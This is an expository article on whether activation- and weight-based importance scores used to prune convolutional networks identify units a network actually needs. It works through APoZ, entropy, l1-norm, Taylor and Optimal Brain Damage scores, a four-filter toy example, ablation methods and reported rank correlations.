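# Do activation- and weight-based filter importance scores identify units that a network actually needs?

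## What the scores measure and what "need" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern the arithmetic are its weights. Training gradually adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on example data. Trained networks are often larger than they need to be, so engineers who want to run one on a phone prune it by permanently deleting some of its parts. They give each part an importance score, a simple statistic such as how strongly the part responds on average or how large its weights are, and delete the parts with the lowest scores.

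A ranking can work well for pruning and still be wrong about which units the network relies on. Inferring that a high-scoring unit is needed, or that a low-scoring one does little, is a claim about how the network works. Whether that claim holds depends on what the score measures and on what "need" means.

### Filters, feature maps and the pruning recipe

Most of the early work on these scores concerns convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s. Their basic part is the filter, a small block of weights that the network applies at every position of an image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and adds another learned number, the bias. Take a filter with three weights in a row, −1, 0 and 1, and a bias of zero. It gives 9 on neighbouring pixels of brightness (0, 0, 9), 0 on (9, 9, 9), and −9 on (9,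 0, 0), so it detects edges that go from dark to light. Each result then passes through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the −9 becomes 0. The resulting grid of numbers, high where the pattern occurs and zero elsewhere, is the filter's feature map, and its entries are the filter's activations.

A layer holds many filters side by side, each with its own map, and the next layer's filters take the whole stack of maps as their input. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, write map k of layer ℓ as

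z(ℓ,k) = g(ℓ,k) · ReLU( z(ℓ−1) ∗ w(ℓ,k) + b(ℓ,k) )

where z(ℓ−1) stands for the maps of the layer before, w for the filter's weights, b for its bias and ∗ for the sliding multiplication. The factor g is a switch: 1 leaves the filter in place and 0 removes it. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that turns up throughout this literature, has 4,224 such switches.

Removing a filter deletes its feature map and the slices of the next layer's filters that take that map as input. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for how many multiplications this saves. Removing one filter from the second layer of a VGG-16 that classifies 32 × 32 images saves 589,824 multiplications in that layer and 294,912 in the next, out of about 313 million in the whole network. Because each filter saves so little, pruning removes hundreds of them.

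The usual method is to score the filters, rank them, prune the lowest-ranked and retrain the network. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm that works backwards from the last convolutional layer. At each layer it scores every filter, keeps the top m, deletes the others and briefly retrains the network so that the remaining weights can adjust. After pruning the first layer, it retrains the whole network for longer. Other papers vary the schedule. Li and colleagues prune several layers at once and retrain once, for a quarter of the original training time. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) work in rounds, each time deleting the units whose score is more than one standard deviation worse than their layer's average, which is about 16% of the units. In every version the final accuracy depends on the retraining as well as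 the score.

### The basic scores

Suppose someone runs N images through the network and records a filter's map, which has M positions, for each image. The simplest summary is mean activation:

mean activation = (sum of all activations) / (N × M)

Molchanov and colleagues justify activation-based scores by arguing that ReLU sets so many activations to zero that a filter acts as a feature detector. It then seems reasonable to assume that a detector with small output matters little for the task.

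APoZ, the average percentage of zeros, comes from Hu and colleagues. It counts silence instead of strength:

APoZ = (number of activations equal to zero) / (N × M)

A high value means low importance. The reasoning is that a unit whose outputs are mostly zero can add very little to later layers or the final result. On 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 classes, 631 units in VGG-16 were zero more than 90% of the time. Layer averages ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last. But a rarely active unit contributes little only on average over images, since a unit that is zero on 95% of photographs may contribute a lot on the other 5%.

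Luo and Wu (2017), in *An Entropy-based Pruning Method for CNN Compression*, object to APoZ on different grounds. A filter whose output is always 0.0001 has no zeros at all, so it looks fully active. A filter that gives nearly the same value on every image carries little information, and APoZ cannot pick it out either. Their alternative is to average each feature map down to one number per image, collect these numbers over an evaluation set (10,000 images in their case, ten per class), and cut the range of values into bins. If p is the share of images that fall in a given bin, the entropy of the filter is

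E = −Σ p log p

with the sum over all bins. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when every image lands in the same bin and highest when the images spread evenly over all of them. The thought behind it is that a filter with the same output for every input cannot help to tell one input from another.

How one draws the bins matters more than it may seem. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, worked with small networks in which each neuron takes input from the entire layer before it. For their ReLU networks they used just two bins, split at zero, and saw no significant difference with more. Under that choice a neuron's entropy depends on nothing but its share of zeros, q:

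E = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The two scores use the same information but rank neurons differently, because entropy peaks at q = 50% and falls to zero at both ends. A neuron that is never zero therefore has the best possible APoZ and the worst possible entropy. Amjad and colleagues also point out that low entropy suggests little influence on classification, but high entropy does not show importance, since a neuron can follow a highly variable feature of the input that is unrelated to the class. They note an exception for low entropy too, since a neuron that picks out one class among many can have low entropy and still be useful. Mittal and colleagues add a variant, scaled entropy, which multiplies entropy by mean activation, reasoning that a varied but very weak output cannot contribute much.

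The l1-norm needs no images at all. It is the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights:

‖F‖₁ = Σ |w|

Li and colleagues reason that filters with small weights tend to produce weak feature maps, compared with the other filters in the same layer. In their VGG-16, pruning the smallest filters preserved accuracy better than pruning random ones in most layers, and in every layer when 90% of the filters were removed. Pruning the largest filters did far more harm. These results support using the score to choose which filters to prune, but they are weaker evidence that any given small filter is unused. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports layers where a relatively small norm is a poor sign that a filter is unimportant. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-110, another image classifier, the norms lie within about 0.3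 of each other, compared with 1.7 in the first layer, which leaves little room for a threshold between filters to keep and filters to prune. In the last layer of ResNet-18, even the smallest norm is around 0.8, and the filters with the smallest norms still contribute significantly.

Sensitivity, finally, uses the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as one nudges each weight. Mittal and colleagues define it as the l1-norm of the gradient with respect to the filter's weights, averaged over images:

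sensitivity = (1/N) Σ ‖∂L/∂F‖₁

where L is the loss on one image. If a filter has a strong influence on the loss, they argue, this gradient should be large. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a filter is not a tiny change. (The Taylor score of Molchanov and colleagues, the absolute product of activation and gradient, is an attempt to estimate the larger step.)

Four of these five scores leave out what the later layers do with a filter's output. If we halve a filter's weights and bias and double the weights that the next layer applies to its map, the network's final outputs don't change, because ReLU(x/2) is half of ReLU(x). But the filter's mean activation and l1-norm halve, and its sensitivity doubles. Its APoZ stays the same, as does its entropy if the bins scale with the range. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different rankings.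 Training does not set these scales at random, so the scores may still carry information in practice, but their definitions don't guarantee it. Comparing scores between layers is even riskier. Amjad and colleagues found that entropy generally rises towards the deeper layers, and they advise against ranking neurons from different layers together. Molchanov and colleagues rescale each layer's scores before comparing them.

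### Four meanings of "need"

"The network needs this unit" can mean at least four things, and a unit may meet one of these standards and fail the others.

In the simplest sense, a network needs a unit if removing it alone raises the loss. Molchanov and colleagues call this measure the oracle and treat it as the standard that scores that take less computation should approximate. They switch off each feature map in turn, record the change in the loss, and switch it back on before testing the next. For VGG-16, this takes 4,224 passes through the data. Because some removals lower the loss, they keep two versions of the oracle, one using the signed change and the other its absolute value.

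A network can also need a unit in the sense that the loss rises when the unit is removed along with others. This is closer to what pruning does, but nobody can measure it in full, because 4,224 maps have 2 to the power of 4,224 subsets. The two meanings lead to different conclusions wherever a network has redundancy, that is, several units with the same information. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, in order of score, because removing one at a time often had a negligible effect. In the fourth hidden layer of one of their networks, which has 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring ones before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so hardly any single neuron there can be necessary, although the group plainly is. They also describe the reverse case, with two on-off neurons where the class is "yes"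 exactly when one of them is on and the other off. Either neuron by itself gives no information about the class, so the network needs both to determine it.

In a third sense, a network needs a unit if no amount of further training makes up for its absence. Mittal and colleagues call a network's capacity to recover plasticity, and use it to explain why networks pruned at random end up about as accurate as carefully pruned ones. They propose judging a score by the damage just after pruning, how much accuracy returns, how quickly it returns, and how much data that takes. A network can lose a lot of accuracy when pruned and still recover it. When Hu and colleagues removed units from four blocks of VGG-16 at once, the share of photographs with the right class among the network's five best guesses fell from 88.4% to 46.7%, then rose to 89.6% after retraining. The unpruned network didn't get this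 extra training, so the comparison favors the pruned one, but it is still fairly clear that the network had been using those units and could learn to do without them.

The last meaning concerns one behaviour instead of overall performance. A network may need a unit in order to recognise otters, or to do addition, and for nothing else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, test needs of this kind in language models. For each of six tasks they use a score to pick out a circuit, the set of components that ranks high across examples of the task. They set the circuit's components to zero and compare the accuracy with what is left after zeroing a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

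necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

The random set serves as a control because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. A circuit that does more damage than the random set may still not be specific to its task, so they also zero the circuits of the other five tasks. With one of their two scoring methods, circuits made of large components did only 0.7 percentage points more damage to their own task than the other tasks' circuits did, so those components were important but not specific to one task.

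### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Except where retraining is involved, all of this depends on ablation, which means switching a unit off in a network that otherwise stays the same. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero on every input, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average output over a set of inputs. Both stop the unit's output from depending on the input, as intended, but they also replace it with a fixed value that later layers use in their computations.

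Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage caused by replacing a unit's output. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value acts as false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Only deletion bears on whether the network needs the unit. To isolate it, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that keeps the loss lowest. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage, so any damage beyond this minimum must be spoofing. They tested the method on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did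 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage under those two common methods came from the replacement value.

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated growing numbers of feature maps in convolutional networks and found zero significantly less damaging than the mean. A likely reason is that ReLU maps are often at zero anyway, whereas a unit may seldom or never take its average value. In many recent language models the choice hardly matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in performance under the two methods and reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are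 close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. For GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

### Four filters and eight images

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the scores and the meanings of "need" can differ. It has four filters, A to D, and each filter's map is a single number. Images 1 to 4 show dogs, image 8 shows an otter, and images 5 to 7 show neither. The next layer outputs "dog" when C + D exceeds 1 and "otter" when B exceeds 1. With all four filters in place, the network classifies all eight images correctly.

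| Filter | Output on images 1 to 8 | Mean activation | APoZ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0% | 0 bits |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 0.54 bits |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 bit |

For B, seven images fall in one bin and one in another, so the entropy is −(7/8) log₂(7/8) − (1/8) log₂(1/8), or about 0.169 + 0.375 = 0.544 bits. Mean activation and APoZ both rank the filters, from most to least important, as A, then C and D tied, then B. Entropy ranks C and D first, then B, then A. An engineer who had to delete one filter would choose B by mean activation or APoZ, but A by entropy.

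Instead of scoring the filters, we can remove them and measure the damage. A outputs 5 everywhere, so we can fold that constant into the next layer's bias and delete the filter without doing any damage. Li and colleagues credit Adam Polyak and Lior Wolf with the observation that a nearly constant map acts like an additional bias. If we replace A with its constant and set any other removed filter to zero, the damage is as follows.

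| Filters removed | Images with a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| A alone, C alone or D alone | 0 |
| B alone | 1 |
| A and C, or A and D | 0 |
| B and any one of the others | 1 |
| C and D | 4 |

B is the only filter whose removal alone does harm, yet mean activation and APoZ both rank it last. They rank A first, although a constant can replace it. Entropy ranks A correctly but still puts C and D above B. Either copy can be removed without harm, because 2 + 0 is still more than 1. Entropy's ranking of C and D happens to reflect the harm of losing both, but it cannot reflect the fact that they are copies, since each filter's score depends on that filter alone. If only two filters can be kept, entropy selects C and D, and the network gets the otter wrong. Keeping B and either copy gets every image right.

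Measuring the loss from removing each filter doesn't solve the problem by itself. If only one filter can be kept, removing filters one at a time makes B look like the best choice, but a network with only B fails on all four dogs, while one with only C fails just on the otter. Measuring again after every removal solves this, because once D is gone, the new measurement shows that removing C causes errors on four images.

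The standard deviation of the activations, another criterion that Molchanov and colleagues list, matches the results of removing filters one at a time. It is 1.32 for B, 1 for C and D, and 0 for A. But this match depends on B's output being 4. If the output were 2 and the next layer doubled it to compensate, B's standard deviation would drop to 0.66, below that of the copies, while the network would classify exactly as before. The l1-norm can't be determined from the table. A filter with a bias of 5 and all weights zero would produce A's outputs, and would rank first by mean activation and last by l1-norm. Sensitivity can underrate B because ReLU is flat wherever its output is zero. B's weights therefore receive a gradient from at most one image in eight, and even that gradient is close to zero if the network is already confident about the otter.

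The method of ablation also changes the results. Suppose the next layer detects a dog when A + C + D exceeds 6. As long as A is 5, this is equivalent to the original test. Mean ablation of A changes nothing, but zero ablation makes the network miss all four dogs. A then looks as important as C and D together, although all of that damage is spoofing. Under the original test, zero ablation of both C and D also makes the network miss four dogs. Mean ablation instead sets each copy to 1, a value neither ever takes, so the sum is 2 on every image and the network wrongly reports dogs in images 5 to 8. Both methods produce four errors, but on entirely different images.

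If the network is retrained after C and D are removed, training could turn A, which carries no information, into a new dog detector. In that case, the network never needed C and D in the lasting sense. Retraining could replace B in the same way, but only if the retraining images include otters, and a small sample may contain no images of a rare class.

Rarity also directly changes the scores. If otters appear in one image out of a thousand instead of one in eight, B's mean activation falls to 0.004, its APoZ rises to 99.9%, and its entropy falls to about 0.01 bits. Removing B then lowers overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to overlook, although the network still misses every otter.

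## Scores checked against the damage from removing each feature map

The four-filter network is small enough that one can remove each filter in turn and count the mistakes. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues did much the same with a full-sized network. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Birds-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, until it named the right species for 72.2% of the test photographs. Then they measured the removal loss of each of the 4,224 feature maps on the nearly 6,000 training photographs, ranked the maps by that loss, and checked how closely the scores that take less compute reproduce the ranking.

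### Absolute and signed changes in loss

With every feature map in place, the loss was 0.00461, so the network fitted its training photographs almost perfectly. In both the first and the last convolutional layer, many removals hardly changed the loss, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it slightly. Maps in deeper layers typically mattered less, but every layer had maps near both the top and the bottom of the overall ranking.

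Molchanov and colleagues then pruned the network by this ranking in two different orders, without retraining it or repeating the measurements along the way. Ranking by signed change first removes the maps whose absence lowers the loss most, and only later those that make no difference. Ranking by absolute change first removes the maps that make the least difference in either direction. The absolute order kept accuracy higher, even though the signed order starts with removals that appear to improve the network. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to large changes accumulating and making the network unstable.

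A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two units have outputs a and b, both equal to 1.5, and the loss is (a + b − 2)². The sum is 3, so the loss is 1. Removing either unit lowers the sum to 1.5 and the loss to 0.25, which looks like an improvement. Removing both lowers the sum to 0 and raises the loss to 4. Each measurement was correct, but only for a network that still had the other unit. Removing a unit that changes almost nothing leaves the rest of the network roughly as it was when the measurements were made, so they stay valid for longer. The signed order also had very little to gain in the bird network, because the loss there cannot fall below zero and so no removal could lower it by more than 0.00461.

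### Deriving the Taylor score

Measuring removal loss is slow, and the whole job has to start again once some maps are gone. The Taylor score estimates all 4,224 changes from a single pass. Write C(h) for the loss as a function of one activation h, with everything else in the network held fixed. Removing the unit sets h to zero, so the change we want is C(0) − C(h). Taylor's theorem relates the two values through the slope of the loss at the current activation:

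C(0) = C(h) − h · C′(h) + R

The remainder R equals ½ · h² · C″(ξ), where C″ is the second derivative, or curvature, and ξ is some number between 0 and h. Subtracting C(h) from both sides, dropping R and taking the absolute value leaves

|C(0) − C(h)| ≈ |h · C′(h)|

which is activation times gradient. A feature map has M activations, so Molchanov and colleagues average the product over the map, take the absolute value, and then average over images:

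Taylor score = average over images of | (1/M) Σ activation × gradient |

Training already computes both factors, so the score costs almost nothing extra.

One of the two things the derivation leaves out is the remainder. Molchanov and colleagues drop it mainly because it takes a lot of computation, though they also argue that ReLU tends to keep it small. Where the loss curves sharply between the current activation and zero, the slope at the current activation poorly predicts how much the loss will change when the activation is set to zero.

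It also leaves out interactions between units, because it treats each unit as if all the others would stay. Suppose two identical units have outputs a and b, both equal to 2, and the loss is (a + b − 4)². The loss is 0 with both units, 4 with one, and 16 with neither. Adding the increases from the two single removals predicts a loss of only 8. The missing 8 comes from a cross term that depends on both units at once, so a score computed for one unit at a time can't include it. The redundancy of filters C and D is the same kind of interaction.

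### Optimal Brain Damage

The idea of estimating removal loss from derivatives is much older. In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a single weight as the change in training error caused by deleting it. They complained that earlier methods had simply equated saliency with the size of the weight. Their approximation keeps the term that the Taylor score drops and drops the term that it keeps. At the end of training the network sits at a minimum of the loss, where the average slope is zero, so they discarded the slope and used the curvature:

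saliency = ½ × (second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight) × (weight)²

Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error far less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well for about the first 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the actual error rose above the prediction. They attributed this to the neglected cross terms, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to the loss not being exactly quadratic. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), Babak Hassibi and David Stork criticised the method mainly for omitting the cross terms, and also warned that small weights can be necessary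 for a low error.

The Taylor score can still work when the average slope is zero after training, because it takes the absolute value of activation times slope for each image before averaging. Suppose a unit outputs 3 on each of two images, and the loss is (h − 2)² on one and (h − 4)² on the other. At h = 3 the slopes are 2 and −2. They average to zero, as expected after training, so a signed first-order estimate would also be zero. The absolute products are |3 × 2| and |3 × (−2)|, so the Taylor score is 6. Setting the unit to zero raises the loss by 3 on one image and by 15 on the other, an average of 9. The curvature term gives ½ × 2 × 3² = 9, which is exact here because both losses are quadratic. The Taylor score is a cruder estimate, but it is far from zero. Molchanov and colleagues point out that if the product of activation and slope is normally distributed around zero, the average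 of its absolute value is proportional to its standard deviation, and they found this spread informative in practice.

### Agreement with the measured ranking

To compare each score with removal loss, Molchanov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation:

S = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of maps and d is the difference between a map's positions in the two rankings. For example, if two rankings of five maps are the same except that the first two maps are swapped and the last two are swapped, then Σ d² = 4 and S = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A random ranking of the real network's maps gave S = 0.0.

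The table gives the correlation within each layer, averaged over layers, for two networks and three image collections. Flowers-102 contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. AlexNet is an older and smaller classifier with five convolutional layers. The weight norm here is the mean of the squared weights. For APoZ, a positive number means that removing maps with fewer zeros tended to do more damage, as expected. The OBD column shows results for Optimal Brain Damage applied to whole maps.

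| Network and task | Weight norm | Mean activation | APoZ | OBD | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On birds and flowers, the Taylor score agrees best with removal loss for both networks, followed by mean activation, APoZ and weight norm. On ImageNet, weight norm is level with the Taylor score, while mean activation and APoZ are almost uncorrelated with removal loss. AlexNet appears in three of the rows, so network design cannot explain the difference. Measurement noise is also an unlikely explanation. Molchanov and colleagues measured removal loss on only 5,000 ImageNet photographs, but noise would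 have lowered every correlation, including that of weight norm.

The rows differ in how the networks learned their task. The bird and flower networks started with filters trained on ImageNet and were then trained further for a short time. A filter that once helped to recognise trucks may have kept its large weights even though it is now silent and useless. Weight norm would overrate such a filter, while the activation scores would rate it correctly. On ImageNet itself, a filter that is silent on most photographs may still be useful because it detects one of the 1,000 classes, as filter B did with the otter. This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment did not test it. Whatever the cause, a score's correlation with damage on one task is a poor basis for trusting that score on another.

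The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between layers. In the bird VGG-16, the Taylor score's correlation was 0.95 in the first convolutional layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last, where mean activation did just as well. Weight norm ranged from 0.57 in the second layer to 0.12 in the eleventh. Raw scores are also hard to compare across layers. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all 4,224 maps together by the raw Taylor score, the correlation was only 0.14, but it rose to 0.73 once they divided each layer's scores by their overall size. One likely reason is that the factor 1/M makes the score an average over the map. Removing a map changes all of its activations at once, so the first-order estimate of the damage is the sum over the map, and the average understates it most in the early layers, where the maps are largest.

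A score can have a very high correlation and still be badly wrong about any one filter. Suppose a score ranks a layer of 512 filters perfectly, except that it puts the most important one last. That filter is off by 511 places and each of the others by one, so Σ d² = 511² + 511, and the formula gives S = 1 − 6/513, or about 0.988. Someone using this score to find filters the network can do without would start with the one whose removal does the most damage.

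Molchanov and colleagues also compared the scores by pruning with them. On ImageNet they removed AlexNet's maps one at a time, with 100 training updates after each removal. The Taylor score gave better accuracy than weight norm or random choice, but its lead over random choice was small. For networks with the same number of maps it was 1 to 10%, and for networks needing the same amount of computation it was 0 to 4%. The smaller lead at equal computation implies that the Taylor score tended to keep maps that cost more to compute, which accounts for part of its advantage at equal map counts. With 1,000 updates after each removal, both methods improved significantly. (Whether removal loss predicts performance after retraining is a separate matter, with experiments of its own.)

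### Rescaling a filter without changing the network

Some of the disagreement between the scores and removal loss follows from the definitions alone. Halving a filter's weights and doubling the next layer's, as in the earlier example, is one case of a general rule. Let a filter have weights w and bias b, and let v be the weights that the next layer applies to its map. Choose any positive number k, multiply w and b by k, and divide v by k. Since ReLU(kx) = k · ReLU(x) for positive k, the new map is

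ReLU( kw ∗ x + kb ) = k · ReLU( w ∗ x + b )

so it is k times the old map z. The next layer then computes (v/k) ∗ (kz) = v ∗ z, exactly as before. Every later activation is the same, and so is the loss on every image.

Mean activation and the l1-norm are multiplied by k, as they were halved in the earlier example, and APoZ again stays the same. Sensitivity is divided by k because the weights are k times as large, so a change of a given size is a k times smaller fraction of them and affects the loss k times less. The Taylor score stays the same because the activation is multiplied by k and the gradient with respect to it is divided by k, so their product is unchanged.

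Removal loss doesn't change either, since the two networks are identical once the filter is gone. But k can differ for each filter, so one can choose values of k that put a layer's filters in any order by mean activation, provided that none of them is always zero, while their ranking by removal loss stays fixed. The same is true of the l1-norm and sensitivity. A score that depends on k therefore cannot agree with removal loss in every network, though it may agree well in some. APoZ does not depend on k and still reached only 0.35 on the birds, so independence from k is not enough to make a score good.

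The rule also shows that one can compute the Taylor product from weights instead of activations. Because the loss does not depend on k, its derivative with respect to k is zero, and working out that derivative at k = 1 gives

Σ (weight × gradient) over the filter's weights and bias = Σ (weight × gradient) over the next layer's weights v

Both sums equal activation times gradient, summed over the map. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) proves this for ReLU and similar units, as a kind of conservation law.

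Training may settle on sensible values of k, because many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Among all values of k, this penalty is smallest when the filter's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. To the extent that training reaches this balance, a filter with small incoming weights also has small outgoing ones, so its effect on the next layer is weak. This may partly explain why weight norm can do fairly well on a network trained at length on a single task.

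Two experiments show how much depends on that balance. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and multiplied channels at random by 1, 128 or 4,096, with compensating changes that kept the network's function the same. They then removed the smallest individual weights, returned the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained, so the rescaling could affect the result only by changing which weights were removed. It made almost no difference when 10% of the weights were removed. When 80% were removed, accuracy was 66.5% without the rescaling and 15.8% with it. A score that Gonon and colleagues designed to be unaffected by such rescaling gave 66.0% either way.

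In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) rescaled the 256 units that feed the last layer of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100. Asiaee selected the half of the units with the highest activation variance before and after rescaling. The two sets had an overlap of 0.35 (shared units divided by units in either set), close to the one third expected from two random halves. Multiplying the variance by the sum of the squared outgoing weights cancels the scaling factors, and with this corrected score the two sets were identical. On the trained networks without rescaling, however, the corrected score was hardly better than plain variance. Asiaee swapped the activations of kept units between images and checked whether the reduced network still gave the same answers as the full one. With three quarters of the units kept, the answers matched 85.8% of the time with the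 corrected score and 85.0% with plain variance, which was not a significant difference.

### Batch normalisation

Most image networks since VGG-16 have a further step between the filter and the ReLU. Batch normalisation takes a filter's raw output y, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

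If we multiply the filter's weights by k, then y, its mean and its standard deviation all grow by k, so the factor cancels without any change to the next layer. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that the weights could in theory shrink to almost nothing without any loss of performance. In such a network, a small norm does not even imply a weak feature map, and that implication was the original argument for using the norm. Sensitivity still shrinks by a factor of k, while mean activation and the Taylor score, both measured after the ReLU, do not change.

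A network with batch normalisation can still be rescaled without changing its function, by multiplying γ and β by k and dividing the outgoing weights by k. When k is greater than 1, this raises the mean activation but not the filter's own norm. Ye and colleagues also describe this effect but still prefer γ as a measure of importance, because it always multiplies a normalised quantity.

### The 2019 follow-up

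Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, returned to the problem in networks that use batch normalisation. They defined importance as the squared change in loss when a feature map is removed. To estimate it, they attached a multiplier with value 1 to each map and used the gradient of the loss with respect to that multiplier. They tested the estimate on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A ResNet-18 consists mainly of residual blocks, which are pairs of convolutional layers whose output is added to the block's input.

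In the first layer of each block, the correlation with removal loss was 0.955 when the switch came after the batch normalisation and 0.275 when it came before. The formula for batch normalisation suggests why. When the switch comes first, turning it from 1 to 0.9 shrinks the map by a tenth, but the normalisation scales the map back up, so the slope is practically zero. Turning the switch to 0 destroys the map's information, and the slope at 1 does not reflect that damage.

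The 0.955 correlation is for those first layers only. The correlation was 0.811 for the second layer of each block and 0.924 for all layers ranked together. Including curvature raised the three figures to 0.968, 0.849 and 0.957. Weight norm reached 0.66 and 0.68 within the two kinds of layer but 0.86 over all layers together, which suggests that much of its agreement came from differences between layers. The paper's headline result of more than 93% on ImageNet is also for all layers together, so it may partly reflect such differences too. Within layers, the Spearman correlations on ImageNet were as follows.

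| Network | Weight norm | γ | Taylor score of 2016 | Taylor score of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The 2016 version of the Taylor score, which uses the activations of each layer's output, agreed with removal loss slightly less than weight norm did on all three networks. The two had been level on AlexNet. The 2016 version's clear lead on birds and flowers therefore did not carry over to networks trained and tested on ImageNet, but the new version restored that lead. The batch normalisation scale γ agreed with removal loss even less than weight norm did.

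In the same study, Molchanov and colleagues found that rankings computed once did much worse than rankings recomputed during pruning, even when they ranked filters by removal loss. On ResNet-18, without retraining, removing filters by their original removal losses did significantly more damage than removing them by losses measured again at each step. Choosing one filter at a time seems to be enough when few filters are removed. The researchers tried every combination of removals in the 16-filter first layer of a small network, and the best combination was not significantly better than removing the least damaging filter each time.

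Optimal Brain Damage's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with removal loss over all layers of ResNet-18, yet the method pruned poorly without retraining. The correlation was computed from squared estimates, but pruning used the signed values, as the original method prescribes. Pruning therefore began with filters whose removal seemed to lower the loss, and the network became unstable, much as in the bird experiment.

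In this study, the researchers also compared the scores with random choice, using a ResNet-20 that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They pruned the first layer of every residual block and retrained the network during pruning. With about 35% of the filters in those layers left, accuracy was 89.8% with the Taylor score, 89.7% with measured removal loss, 71.5% with random choice and 62.0% with weight norm. Weight norm did worse than random choice here, even though it had a clearly positive correlation with removal loss on the related ResNet-18. With about 70% left, the gaps were smaller: 91.5% for the Taylor score, 88.2% for random choice and 86.9% for weight norm.

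### Agreement during training and between runs

The correlation also changes during training. In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) removed the filters of a small CIFAR-10 network one at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy. Early in training, the Taylor score's correlation with this drop was close to the 0.73 that Molchanov and colleagues had reported for VGG-16, but it fell significantly as training converged. Prakash and colleagues explain that a filter that has learned a useful feature no longer contributes to the error, so its gradient is low. The Taylor score multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it rates such a filter as unimportant even when its activation is high.

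This is hard to reconcile with the bird experiment, in which VGG-16 had trained for 60 epochs to a loss near zero and the correlation was still 0.73. One study used the loss on training images and the other used accuracy, and a filter can affect the loss without changing any answers. The averaging method may also matter. The 2019 paper reports very low correlations when it summed the products over a large set of weights before squaring, and it attributes them to average gradients that tend to zero at convergence. A low Taylor score on a fully trained network is therefore weaker evidence that a filter is useless than the 2016 correlations suggest.

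Of the scores Prakash and colleagues tested, the one that best matched the drop in accuracy measures how much a filter's weights overlap with those of the other filters in its layer. Its rank correlation with the drop was 0.58, and the other scores did very poorly. Unlike the basic scores, it accounts for redundancy, although it uses only the weights.

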